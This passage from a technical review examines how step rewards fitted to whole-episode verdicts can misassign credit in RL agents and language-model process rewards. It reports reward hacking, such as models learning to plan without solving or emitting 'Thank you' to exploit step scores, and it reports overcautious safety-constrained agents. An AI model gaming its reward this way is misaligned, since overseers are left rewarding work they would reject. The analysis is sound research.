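Early and colleagues ran the first direct test. In four treasure tasks, the agent makes 100 moves, and the record of each step shows only the agent's position. In a fifth task, a lunar lander must spend 50 steps on a landing pad and then take off and hover. A program calculated each verdict by summing the true rewards, which depended on the history.

They trained four reward models on the same episodes. The additive model was a neural network that gave each step a reward based on that step's record alone. The other three included an LSTM, so their rewards could depend on earlier steps. On the task that requires a key, the additive model had a mean squared error of 7.76 on new episodes, compared with 0.36, 0.39 and 0.49 for the others. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 2.8 points for the additive model and 0.6 or 0.7 for the others,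 in a task where the treasure gives one point per step.

In a simpler experiment that isolates the cause, each step came with a number that counted towards the total only if a switch was on. The additive model worked when the records included the switch's position, but failed when they included only whether someone pressed the switch at that step, because the position then had to be inferred from all the earlier presses. With a dial in place of the switch, the additive model's error was 5.49, against 0.11 to 0.43 for the recurrent models.

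Early and colleagues also swapped verdicts between episodes at random to imitate careless judging. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the verdicts before the best recurrent model did as badly as the additive model did with correct verdicts.

A model can predict verdicts well and still get the step rewards wrong. On the key task, the recurrent model with the lowest verdict error had a step-reward error of 0.010, about the same as the additive model's 0.011. The other two recurrent models had step-reward errors of 0.001 and 0.002. Like *RUDDER*, the model with the lowest verdict error derives its step rewards from changes in its prediction, so they can have the right sum but be assigned to the wrong steps.

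### The agent that nobody trained

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the rewards from the three recurrent models, giving each agent the model's memory as part of its state. For comparison, they trained agents on the true reward, both with and without the hidden information. They did not train any agent on the additive fit, so its effect on behaviour has to be inferred.

The agents with the true reward and no memory did poorly, but they lacked information they needed to choose correctly, so their failure is not evidence about the additive fit.

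There is fairly strong reason to expect an agent to score close to zero on the key task if its reward depends only on position. Some spot on the map has the highest reward, and an agent with 100 moves does best to go there and stay. If that spot is in the treasure zone, the agent has no reason to fetch the key first, unless the fitted reward happens to favour a route through the key zone. If the spot is anywhere else, the agent never settles on the treasure.

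In the lunar lander task, agents trained on each of the three recurrent models learned to land and collected the full 49 points for staying on the pad. But only agents trained on the best model reliably learned to take off and hover, which earned them about 200 points at their peak. The other agents almost never earned anything for hovering. This shows that flawed step rewards can leave part of a task unlearned, but since all three models had memory, it doesn't show that additivity was the flaw.

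The experiment also used only one mixture of data for each task. For the key task, Early and colleagues generated random episodes and kept a set in which half reached the treasure with the key, a quarter found the key but not the treasure, and a quarter never found the key. A different mixture would generally change the additive fit, but they did not test by how much.

### Running robots with unusual scores

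Tang and colleagues trained agents on rewards from additive methods. They used simulated robots, including a four-legged one called Ant, and hid the usual step rewards. They divided each 1,000-step episode into segments of 5 to 500 steps and gave the agent one score at the end of each segment.

The score was the sum of the hidden rewards, the sum of their squares, the square of their sum, or a smoothed maximum. The squared scores kept the original sign, so bad performance still counted against the agent. The smoothed maximum can be far from a sum. If one step in a segment of 25 earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the rewards sum to 1, but the smoothed maximum gives the segment a score of 11.4 out of a possible 25.

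The table shows the results for Ant, averaged over delays of 25 to 200 steps. A score of 1 would mean the maximum possible reward throughout.

| Method | Sum | Sum of squares | Square of sum | Smoothed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training directly on segment scores | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Learned bonus added to segment scores | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Critic that reads the history | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
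| Averaging the scores | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Fitting to randomly sampled steps | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Transformer with equal weights | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Transformer with learned weights | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The first four methods scored close to zero or below even when the score was an exact sum, so their failures elsewhere are not evidence about additivity. The delay alone was probably enough to make them fail. Tang and colleagues found that Han and colleagues' history-reading critic worked only for short delays. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) likewise notes that delayed rewards hinder learning in practice.

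The fifth method, Ren and colleagues' random sampling, is closest to the additive fit. It kept two thirds of its score under the smoothed maximum but lost most of it under both squared scores. It did worst on the sum of squares, which is itself a sum of step rewards, so a lack of additivity cannot explain that drop.

Part of the drop comes from the scale of the scores. An agent that earns half the maximum reward at every step gets 0.5 under the sum but 0.25 under either squared score. By this rough conversion, 0.33 under the sum corresponds to 0.11 under the squared scores, which is still well above the actual 0.03 and 0.06.

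The transformer with equal weights did better. A transformer is a network that reads a whole sequence, so this method's reward for one step can depend on other steps, even though the method only adds the rewards up. Its result of 0.57 under the sum converts to about 0.32, and it scored 0.28 under the sum of squares. Under the smoothed maximum, it trailed Tang and colleagues' method by 0.06, less than either method's standard deviation. It fell clearly behind, with 0.09 against 0.20, under the square of the sum, which does contain interactions between steps.

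Tang and colleagues conclude that methods built on an equally weighted sum depend heavily on that assumption. The Ant results only partly support this, and each comes from just three runs.

The tasks also don't let the agent profit from stopping partway, which is the danger of an additive reward in the example of the bicycle with four adjustments and no wheel. A robot that runs well at every step does well under all four scores, so even if a reward model predicts the score badly, training on it can still produce the right behaviour.

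### Safety verdicts

Some researchers learn step *costs* from judgements of whole episodes and train the agent to earn a separate, known reward while keeping its total cost below a limit. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) used an evaluator who calls an episode safe only if every step is safe, which makes the verdict conjunctive.

The method copies each episode's label to all of its steps and trains a classifier on these labels. The classifier marks a step as unsafe if it appears in more unsafe episodes than safe ones. Suppose an apprentice does something dangerous on 70% of jobs and picks up a wrench on every job. The classifier will mark picking up a wrench as unsafe, even with data from more of the same apprentice's jobs.

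Chirra and colleagues proved that, if the feedback covers every kind of step, the classifier's only errors are safe steps marked as unsafe. These errors make the agent too cautious.

In several of Chirra and colleagues' tasks, a simulated evaluator judged whole episodes. Three of these tasks limit a running robot's speed. In those, the agents exceeded the limit on fewer than 0.3% of steps and earned between 76% and 94% as much reward as the best agent trained on the true costs. In a task where a car drives in circles, the agent earned only 65% as much. It did better when the researchers loosened the limit on its estimated costs, which suggests that it had been too cautious.

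These agents did well partly because a sum combined with a limit can reproduce the conjunctive verdict, which the sum alone cannot do. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the sum and the limit is 0, an episode is within the limit exactly when every step is safe. An agent then cannot make up for one unsafe step by being careful elsewhere.

The method still needs some safe episodes to learn from. In a driving simulator, the untrained agent drove so recklessly that the evaluator would have had to label every long segment unsafe, so Chirra and colleagues asked for a label at every step instead.

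*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) comes closest to comparing agents trained on additive and history-dependent fits. In its tasks, an episode is acceptable if its total cost is at most 25, but the learner knows neither the costs nor the limit. The baseline learns a cost for each step record and a limit on the sum. *TraCeS* instead uses a recurrent network to give each step a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the factors to estimate the probability that the episode is still acceptable.

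In the main comparison, agents trained on the summed costs exceeded the cost limit in five of eight tasks, though only slightly in one. Agents trained with *TraCeS* stayed within the limit in all eight. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average cost was 284 for agents trained on the summed costs and 17 for those trained with *TraCeS*.

The baseline has the same form as the true rule, a limit on a sum, so this result is weaker evidence against additive fits than it looks. Low and colleagues suggest another reason for the baseline's erratic results. Adding the same constant to the limit and to an episode's total cost leaves the prediction unchanged, so many combinations of costs and limits fit the verdicts equally well. Even agents trained on the true costs with a standard algorithm exceeded the limit in three of the eight tasks.

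Agents trained with *TraCeS* also received the recurrent network's memory as an input, while the baseline has no such memory. This difference can affect performance by itself. In *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (2025), a learning algorithm with an LSTM did better than the same algorithm without one on tasks that depended on the past in more complex ways.

Low and colleagues' results contain further evidence of overcaution. When they ran Chirra and colleagues' method with the limit of 25, the agents used less than a quarter of the allowed cost in five of the eight tasks.

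### Paying only for the current step

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of making a robot's reward depend on its progress through a task. A language model divided each task into steps, such as reaching for an object and then grasping it, and wrote a reward function for each step. In one version, the robot earned only the reward for its current step. In the other, all the rewards were active at once, so the robot could earn reward for a later step before finishing an earlier one. The experiments also varied whether the policy received the current step's number as input.

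The table gives success rates for 18 simulated tasks from three collections.

| Active rewards | Policy sees step number | Meta-World | ManiSkill | SoftGym | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | yes | 92.2% | 62.0% | 49.1% | 67.8% |
| All steps at once | yes | 62.9% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 42.8% |
| Current step only | no | 46.4% | 44.4% | 49.8% | 46.9% |
| All steps at once | no | 53.0% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 40.2% |

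Rewarding only the current step raised average success by 25 percentage points when the policy received the step number as input. Without the step number, the average gain was under 7 points, and on Meta-World rewarding only the current step lowered success. This is probably because the reward for the same movement changed when the task advanced, and the policy's input didn't directly show that the task had advanced.

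The averages give each collection equal weight, although Meta-World supplied ten of the tasks and SoftGym only three. If every task counts equally, the gain without the step number falls to about 3.5 points.

A language model wrote these rewards without any verdicts, so the experiment cannot show what a regression would have learned. Robots rewarded only for the current step also received a one-time bonus whenever they moved on to the next, but Zhang and colleagues removed this bonus when all the rewards were active. Some of the 25 points may therefore come from the bonus.

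In a separate test on three Meta-World tasks, Zhang and colleagues more directly measured the harm from rewarding unfinished steps by introducing random errors into the checks that decide when a step is complete. The robots' success rate fell from 94% without errors to 22% when the checks wrongly accepted 30% of unfinished steps, but only to 66% when they wrongly rejected 30% of finished steps. The next check can correct a wrong rejection, but a wrong acceptance gives the bonus and starts rewarding the next step too early.

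Their larger comparison of 75 tasks also included two sparse rewards, one given only for finishing the whole task and one given for each completed part. Rewarding each part raised success on Meta-World from 7.5% to 16.5% but lowered it on SoftGym, which involves cloth, rope and water, from 37.2% to 7.3%. The effect of partial credit is thus hard to predict for robots, as it is for programs that pass some of their tests.

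Some robots can learn without dividing an episode's score among its steps. *MoRe-ERL* (2025) trains a policy to adjust a planned motion and scores each episode as a whole with a hand-designed reward. When that reward counted collisions and reaching the goal only at the end of the episode, the method did much better than algorithms that learn step by step.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

Researchers still use additive fits. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) fits step rewards by regression to people's ratings of whole segments. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up step rewards to predict which of two clips a person will prefer, and acknowledges that the preferences do not uniquely determine the step rewards. Yet no one appears to have published an experiment that trains agents on additive and history-dependent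 fits to the same non-additive verdicts and keeps everything else equal.

Early and colleagues' key task could be used to test whether the additive fit causes agents to fail. The experimenter would use two verdicts, one that counts the treasure only if the agent has the key and one that always counts it. For each verdict, one reward model would take only the agent's position as input, and another would also take whether the agent has the key. If the additive fit is the cause, agents should fail only when the verdict requires the key and the reward model's input doesn't include whether the agent has it.

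All four agents should see whether they have the key, so that differences in memory cannot explain the result. They should also have the same learning algorithm, training time and delay before the verdict, and none should receive a bonus. The reward models should be the same size and learn from the same judged episodes. If the experimenter refits them during training, all four should follow the same schedule. Early and colleagues fitted their models once, while Tang and colleagues and Low and colleagues kept updating theirs. Repeated updates could correct a distortion or make the agent alternate between bad plans.

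The experimenter should then repeat the test with data from several different policies, because results that depend on which policy collected the data are the clearest sign of the distortion. Each run should record both the fitted reward and the true verdict. If the fitted reward rises during training while the true verdict falls, the agent is learning to earn reward for work the overseer would reject.

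## Does the problem arise when language models are trained?

In the treasure tasks of Early and colleagues, the additive fit predicted verdicts badly because each step record showed only the agent's position. A language model usually has a much fuller record. When it writes the next line of a proof, for example, its input is the question and everything it has written so far. Step rewards that depend on the same input can add up exactly to any verdict. But many different sets of step rewards then fit equally well, so the verdicts do not determine which set training will produce.

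### Many exact fits

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus every token generated so far. The next token is the action, and appending it to the text gives the next state. The states therefore form a tree, and each state contains its whole history.

We can construct an exact fit by assigning 0 to the prompt, the verdict to each finished text, and any number to each unfinished text. Each step's reward is the change in this number, so the rewards in an episode add up to its verdict. With two options at each of ten steps, we can fit all 1,024 verdicts and still choose 1,022 numbers freely.

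Suppose a solution has two steps and passes only if both are right. The table shows four exact fits, all of which give 0 to a wrong first step and to any second step that follows it.

| Fit | First step right | Then second step right | Then second step wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 5 | −4 | −5 |

If every solution has two steps, a model that maximises its total reward gets both right under any of these fits. The differences matter when a response ends in an unusual place. Suppose the model learns to stop after a correct first step. The overseer would fail this response, but the data contain no verdict on solutions that stop there. If the reward for stopping happens to be 0, the unfinished solution gets a total reward of 0 under fit A, 1/3 under B, 1 under C and 5 under D, which is five times what D gives a complete, correct solution.

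The verdicts allow all four fits, so other factors determine which one the reward model learns. A slight penalty on the squared size of the rewards, a common form of regularisation, selects fit B if the reward model stores a separate number for every text. A neural network instead has to generalise from features that many texts share, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Pan and colleagues point out that training the policy leads it to texts increasingly far from those the reward model was trained on. They add that a slight rewording also creates a new state, which helps explain why rewording can change a reward model's score substantially.

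A network can also read the whole text and still rely mostly on the current step. Training can easily lead to this when the judged solutions come from a strong model, whose steps are usually correct. In the example of the bicycle with ten required parts, rewards that ignored the other parts explained 96% of the variance in the verdicts when each part's success rate was 0.99. Once a network has learned whether each line of a proof looks right, learning how the lines combine may improve its fit just as little. Its step rewards would then have the same distortions as the bicycle's, even though its input contains all the information needed to avoid them.

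### When earlier text is missing

Cutting the input brings the distortion back. Suppose a task has three required parts, an agent gets each one right half the time, independently, and the record of each step shows only that step and the one before it. If the second part is wrong, the least-squares fit gives a total of 0, which matches the verdict. If the second part is right, the fit can only add separate contributions from the first and third parts, because no record shows both. The total is then 0.75 when both are right, 0.25 when one is, and −0.25 when neither is. An attempt with only the first part wrong therefore gets 0.25, although its verdict is 0.

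Many language-model agents work with truncated histories. ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent does household tasks. In *TrajEvolve* (2026), *Back to the Definition* (2026) and *TRCA* (2026), the agent's prompt for this game contains the task, the number of steps taken so far, and only the most recent observations and actions. A reward model given the same input would also lack the earlier steps. If the agent heated a mug before those recent steps, the input might not indicate that the mug is hot.

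A summary of the history can keep everything the verdict depends on. In *BLPO* (2026), the summary for ALFWorld records which conditions of the task the agent has met, much like the internal state of a reward machine. For WebShop, a simulated online shop, the summary leaves out the specific search terms and products. This omission is harmless if the remaining facts show whether the agent's choices match the request. If they don't, two sessions with the same summary may deserve different verdicts.

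Even a complete transcript can omit something important when the agent acts on outside software. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves that text, actions and outcomes together may not reveal even the sign of an action's credit. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons, its choice always matches a hidden coin toss, and it always succeeds. The logs would be identical whether the first button always works and the second works only when the coin favours it, or the other way round. Yet the first button is better by half a point in the first case and worse by half a point in the second.

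### Spreading a score over the text

*ProgRM* (2025), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives the usual reason for dividing an outcome score among steps: the undivided score can penalise good steps in failed attempts.

Of the methods for language models, *SPA-RL* (2025) is the closest to the additive fit. An estimator scores each step's contribution, and the scores add up to the agent's estimated task completion and serve as intermediate rewards. The method assumes that agents complete tasks by accumulating progress, but in the two-project example an agent can do half of each project and complete neither. The scores can reflect this only if the second step's score depends on the first step. Without a final correction like the one in *RUDDER*, the agent could also receive too much reward in episodes that the estimator overrates.

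*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from an existing reward model that gives a complete response one score. It uses the model to score the response after every token and rewards each token with the change in score, as *RUDDER* does for each step. When the question is whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, the word "Yes" at the start of a correct answer gets the largest reward. The token rewards depend on all the earlier text, and they add up to the final score minus the prompt's own score, which is the same for every response to that prompt. In most cases, the token rewards can replace the final reward entirely, but *RED* also allows a mixture of the two.

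The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones may mean little. This affects how the credit is divided but not the total, which is exact only without discounting. If the first of 100 tokens raises the score by 1 and the last lowers it by 1, the rewards cancel without discounting. A discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the final penalty to 0.37, so the response earns 0.63.

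Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, build the sum into the reward model. They compare two language models, one that they train (π) and a fixed reference (π_ref). The score of a response y is

r(y) = β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] = Σₜ β log [ π(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text) ]

where β is a scaling constant. The second form follows because a language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. Each term is the *implicit process reward* for one token, and it depends on everything before that token.

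Training requires only a verdict on each complete response. In one version, an S-shaped function converts the total into a probability that the response is correct, so the total is fitted to the log-odds of a pass rather than to the verdict. The totals cannot match those log-odds for every question, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1 and π therefore cannot make every response more likely than π_ref does. Even if all the responses to an easy question are correct, their scores cannot all be positive. This limitation shifts all the scores for a question up or down together, so the responses can still be ranked correctly.

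The formula also selects one of many ways to divide the score. Yuan and colleagues proved that the running total after any token lies between the average and the maximum final score the response could reach if the reference model finished it. A smaller β moves the total towards the maximum. They fitted the sum of the rewards to the verdicts, but when choosing the best of several answers to a mathematics problem, they rated each answer by its lowest-scoring step.

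Two later methods apply the same log ratio to agents. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), each action's reward depends on all the observations so far, and the summed rewards predict which of two episodes is better. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* avoids training a separate reward model by comparing an agent already trained with reinforcement learning to its reference model.

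### Keeping the final reward

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, trained a language model on implicit process rewards as well as the outcome reward. In each round, the model answered a batch of questions, a program checked the answers, and the researchers used the results to update both the reward model and the language model. After 240 rounds, this model averaged 41.0% on seven tests of mathematics and programming, compared with 36.9% for a model trained on outcomes alone. Both started from a model that scored 28.8%.

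Cui and colleagues concluded that updating the reward model throughout training was key to this success. That fits the earlier argument for refitting after small policy changes. The outcome reward also limits the harm from a bad split but does not remove it, because nothing subtracts the token rewards at the end of a response.

*ATTNSR* (2026) puts a limit on how much the step rewards can add. It measures how strongly an agent's final step drew on each earlier step, using the attention weights inside the model, and follows these links backwards through the episode. A step's credit therefore depends on what came after it as well as on what came before. The intermediate rewards in an episode add up to

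0.25 × C × (outcome − running average outcome)

where C is between 0 and 1 and measures how clear the attention pattern is. The agent also receives the full outcome at the end.

If outcomes are 0 or 1, a failed episode totals at most 0 and a successful one at least 1, so failing never earns the agent more than succeeding. But a policy that succeeds less often can still earn more on average. Suppose the running average is 0.5. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time, with C equal to 1 in its successes and 0 in its failures, averages 0.90. One that succeeds 85% of the time, with C always 0, averages 0.85. The paper acknowledges that its rewards may change which policy is best.

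On 274 ALFWorld tasks that the agent had not trained on, adding the step rewards raised success from 91.2% to 97.1%. A simpler version, which gave later steps more credit without using attention, reached 92.3%. On WebShop, success rose from 40.2% to 41.0%, but the average score fell from 70.7% to 69.7%. Attention is not a reliable guide to credit in general. When Li and colleagues tested an earlier attention-based method on question answering, it did worse than ordinary training.

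*T2SPO* (2026) also keeps the task-level reward. It estimates an agent's progress by comparison with past successful episodes and uses the estimate as extra credit for individual steps.

### Summing the scores of reasoning steps

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest failure of summed step rewards in a language model. They trained a reward model on human labels that marked each step of a mathematical solution as correct or incorrect, then used its scores to train other models. One version of this training maximised the sum of a model's step scores, and the other maximised approximately the lowest score.

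When the step rewards were summed, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Giving the model verified answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. When the minimum step reward was used instead, training remained stable for much longer. Cheng and colleagues report that the best saved version averaged 49.3%, although the five scores they list average 48.3%. Training on verified answers alone gave 48.3%.

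In one of their examples, a model wrote three steps of planning and then six steps of a solution that contained errors. The planning steps scored well, so summing the step rewards made them more likely and made the faulty solution steps less likely. The model learned to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum reward instead of the sum made every step less likely, especially the first incorrect one.

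Accurate scores would not remove this incentive. If every acceptable step scores 0.9, a correct solution in five steps receives a total of 4.5, while ten steps of sensible planning receive 9. If the reward is instead the minimum step score, both receive 0.9, so extra planning brings no gain. But like the sum, the minimum does not require an answer. At training step 270, the model trained on the minimum alone also began to exploit the scores. Cheng and colleagues link this to responses such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or no text at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so it rates such a line highly without any information about whether more text follows.

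Combining the minimum-based scores with verified answers for a tenth of the problems raised the reported average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from AMC23, a test of 40 problems, where the reported score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four tests rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. The combination also had the best average with both of the other base models, so it probably helps, though by less than the rise in the overall average. Verified answers can also mislead training. In another run, with the step scores doubled, the answer checker accepted long, repetitive responses, and training collapsed within five updates of the first ones.

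These experiments test summation, not regression onto verdicts. Nothing tied the sum of the human-labelled scores to the outcome, so a response that contained only planning could get a large total. If step rewards are fitted to verdicts and the data include such responses, fitting should push their totals down. Cui and colleagues also summed their token rewards, and their model did not collapse. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 48.9% on the same five tests, about the same as using the minimum. Its training included a verified outcome for every problem, which may matter more than the choice between a sum and a minimum.

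### Fractions of tests passed

Cui and colleagues gave mathematical answers a reward of 1 or 0, but rewarded code by the fraction of tests it passed. They used this reward both with and without token rewards, so their comparison does not show whether the fraction was better than an all-or-nothing score. The experiment on pass-rate rewards described earlier compared those two scores, and single-attempt accuracy was almost the same with either.

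The fraction of tests passed is a sum over tests, but not necessarily over the parts of a program. Suppose a program has a routine that reads its input and two features that use the input, with one test for each feature. If the input routine works, each working feature adds 0.5 to the score. If it doesn't, the program fails both tests however good the features are. The interaction between the input routine and either feature is therefore 0.5, half as large as for an all-or-nothing verdict on two parts. A reward model that scored each part separately would still give credit for features that cannot run.

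### How far back an outcome can locate an error

A reward model that reads the whole text needs enough evidence to place the credit correctly. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves that outcomes alone provide very little evidence about early steps if later steps tend to blur their effects. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether step t of an H-step process was faulty. With outcomes as the only evidence, a reliable answer requires at least

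n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^{H−t} · Δ²)

independent outcomes, as long as η^{H−t}Δ² is at most 1. Here ε is the sum of the test's two error rates, false alarms and missed faults. Δ² measures how much the fault changes the situation immediately after step t, and η is the largest fraction of that difference that can survive each later step. If η is less than 1, the number of outcomes needed grows exponentially with the distance from the step to the end.

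With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes are enough to judge a step up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32 steps. Doubling the data extends the limit by only 6.6 steps in the first case and about two in the second. The guarantee of Jia and colleagues is consistent with this, because it depends on coverage that grows exponentially with length in Emadi's setting.

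If no later step in a proof can repair an error, Emadi's results imply that η is at most the success rate of each later step. If that rate is 0.9 and 50 steps remain, a proof with a sound beginning passes about 0.5% of the time, and one with a flawed beginning never passes. Almost every proof fails either way, so the verdicts give little information about whether the beginning was sound. The additive credits for the bicycle parts were so small because success rates multiplied in the same way.

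Emadi shows that if the outcomes of continuations run from the same point have a correlation of 0.2, even 500 continuations provide only as much information as five independent ones. This limit does not apply when a model samples continuations independently from one fixed text, but the difference between a good step and a bad one may still be too small to measure without a lot of computation.

Labels for individual steps avoid this problem, but an engineer still has to decide how to combine them. Emadi notes that a process with 100 steps and 99% accuracy at each averages 99 correct steps, but has only a 37% chance of having no errors. Both figures rise with accuracy, so they conflict only when a model has to trade one for the other. Suppose one model always makes exactly one error in a 100-step proof, while another makes no errors half the time and ten errors the other half. The first model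 averages more correct steps, 99 compared with 95, but it never produces a valid proof, while the second does so half the time.

Training directly on the chance of having no errors is difficult at first. With 100 steps and 95% accuracy on each, the gradient is only 0.6% as large as for the number of correct steps. Emadi therefore proposes starting with the number of correct steps and shifting towards the chance of having no errors as accuracy improves.

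Checks partway through a process also shorten the distance between a stage and the result used to judge it. In Emadi's example of a factory with 50 stages, η is 0.85, Δ² is 0.2, and there are 10,000 final test results. Those results can be used to judge only about the last 47 stages, so judging the earliest ones requires at least one intermediate inspection.
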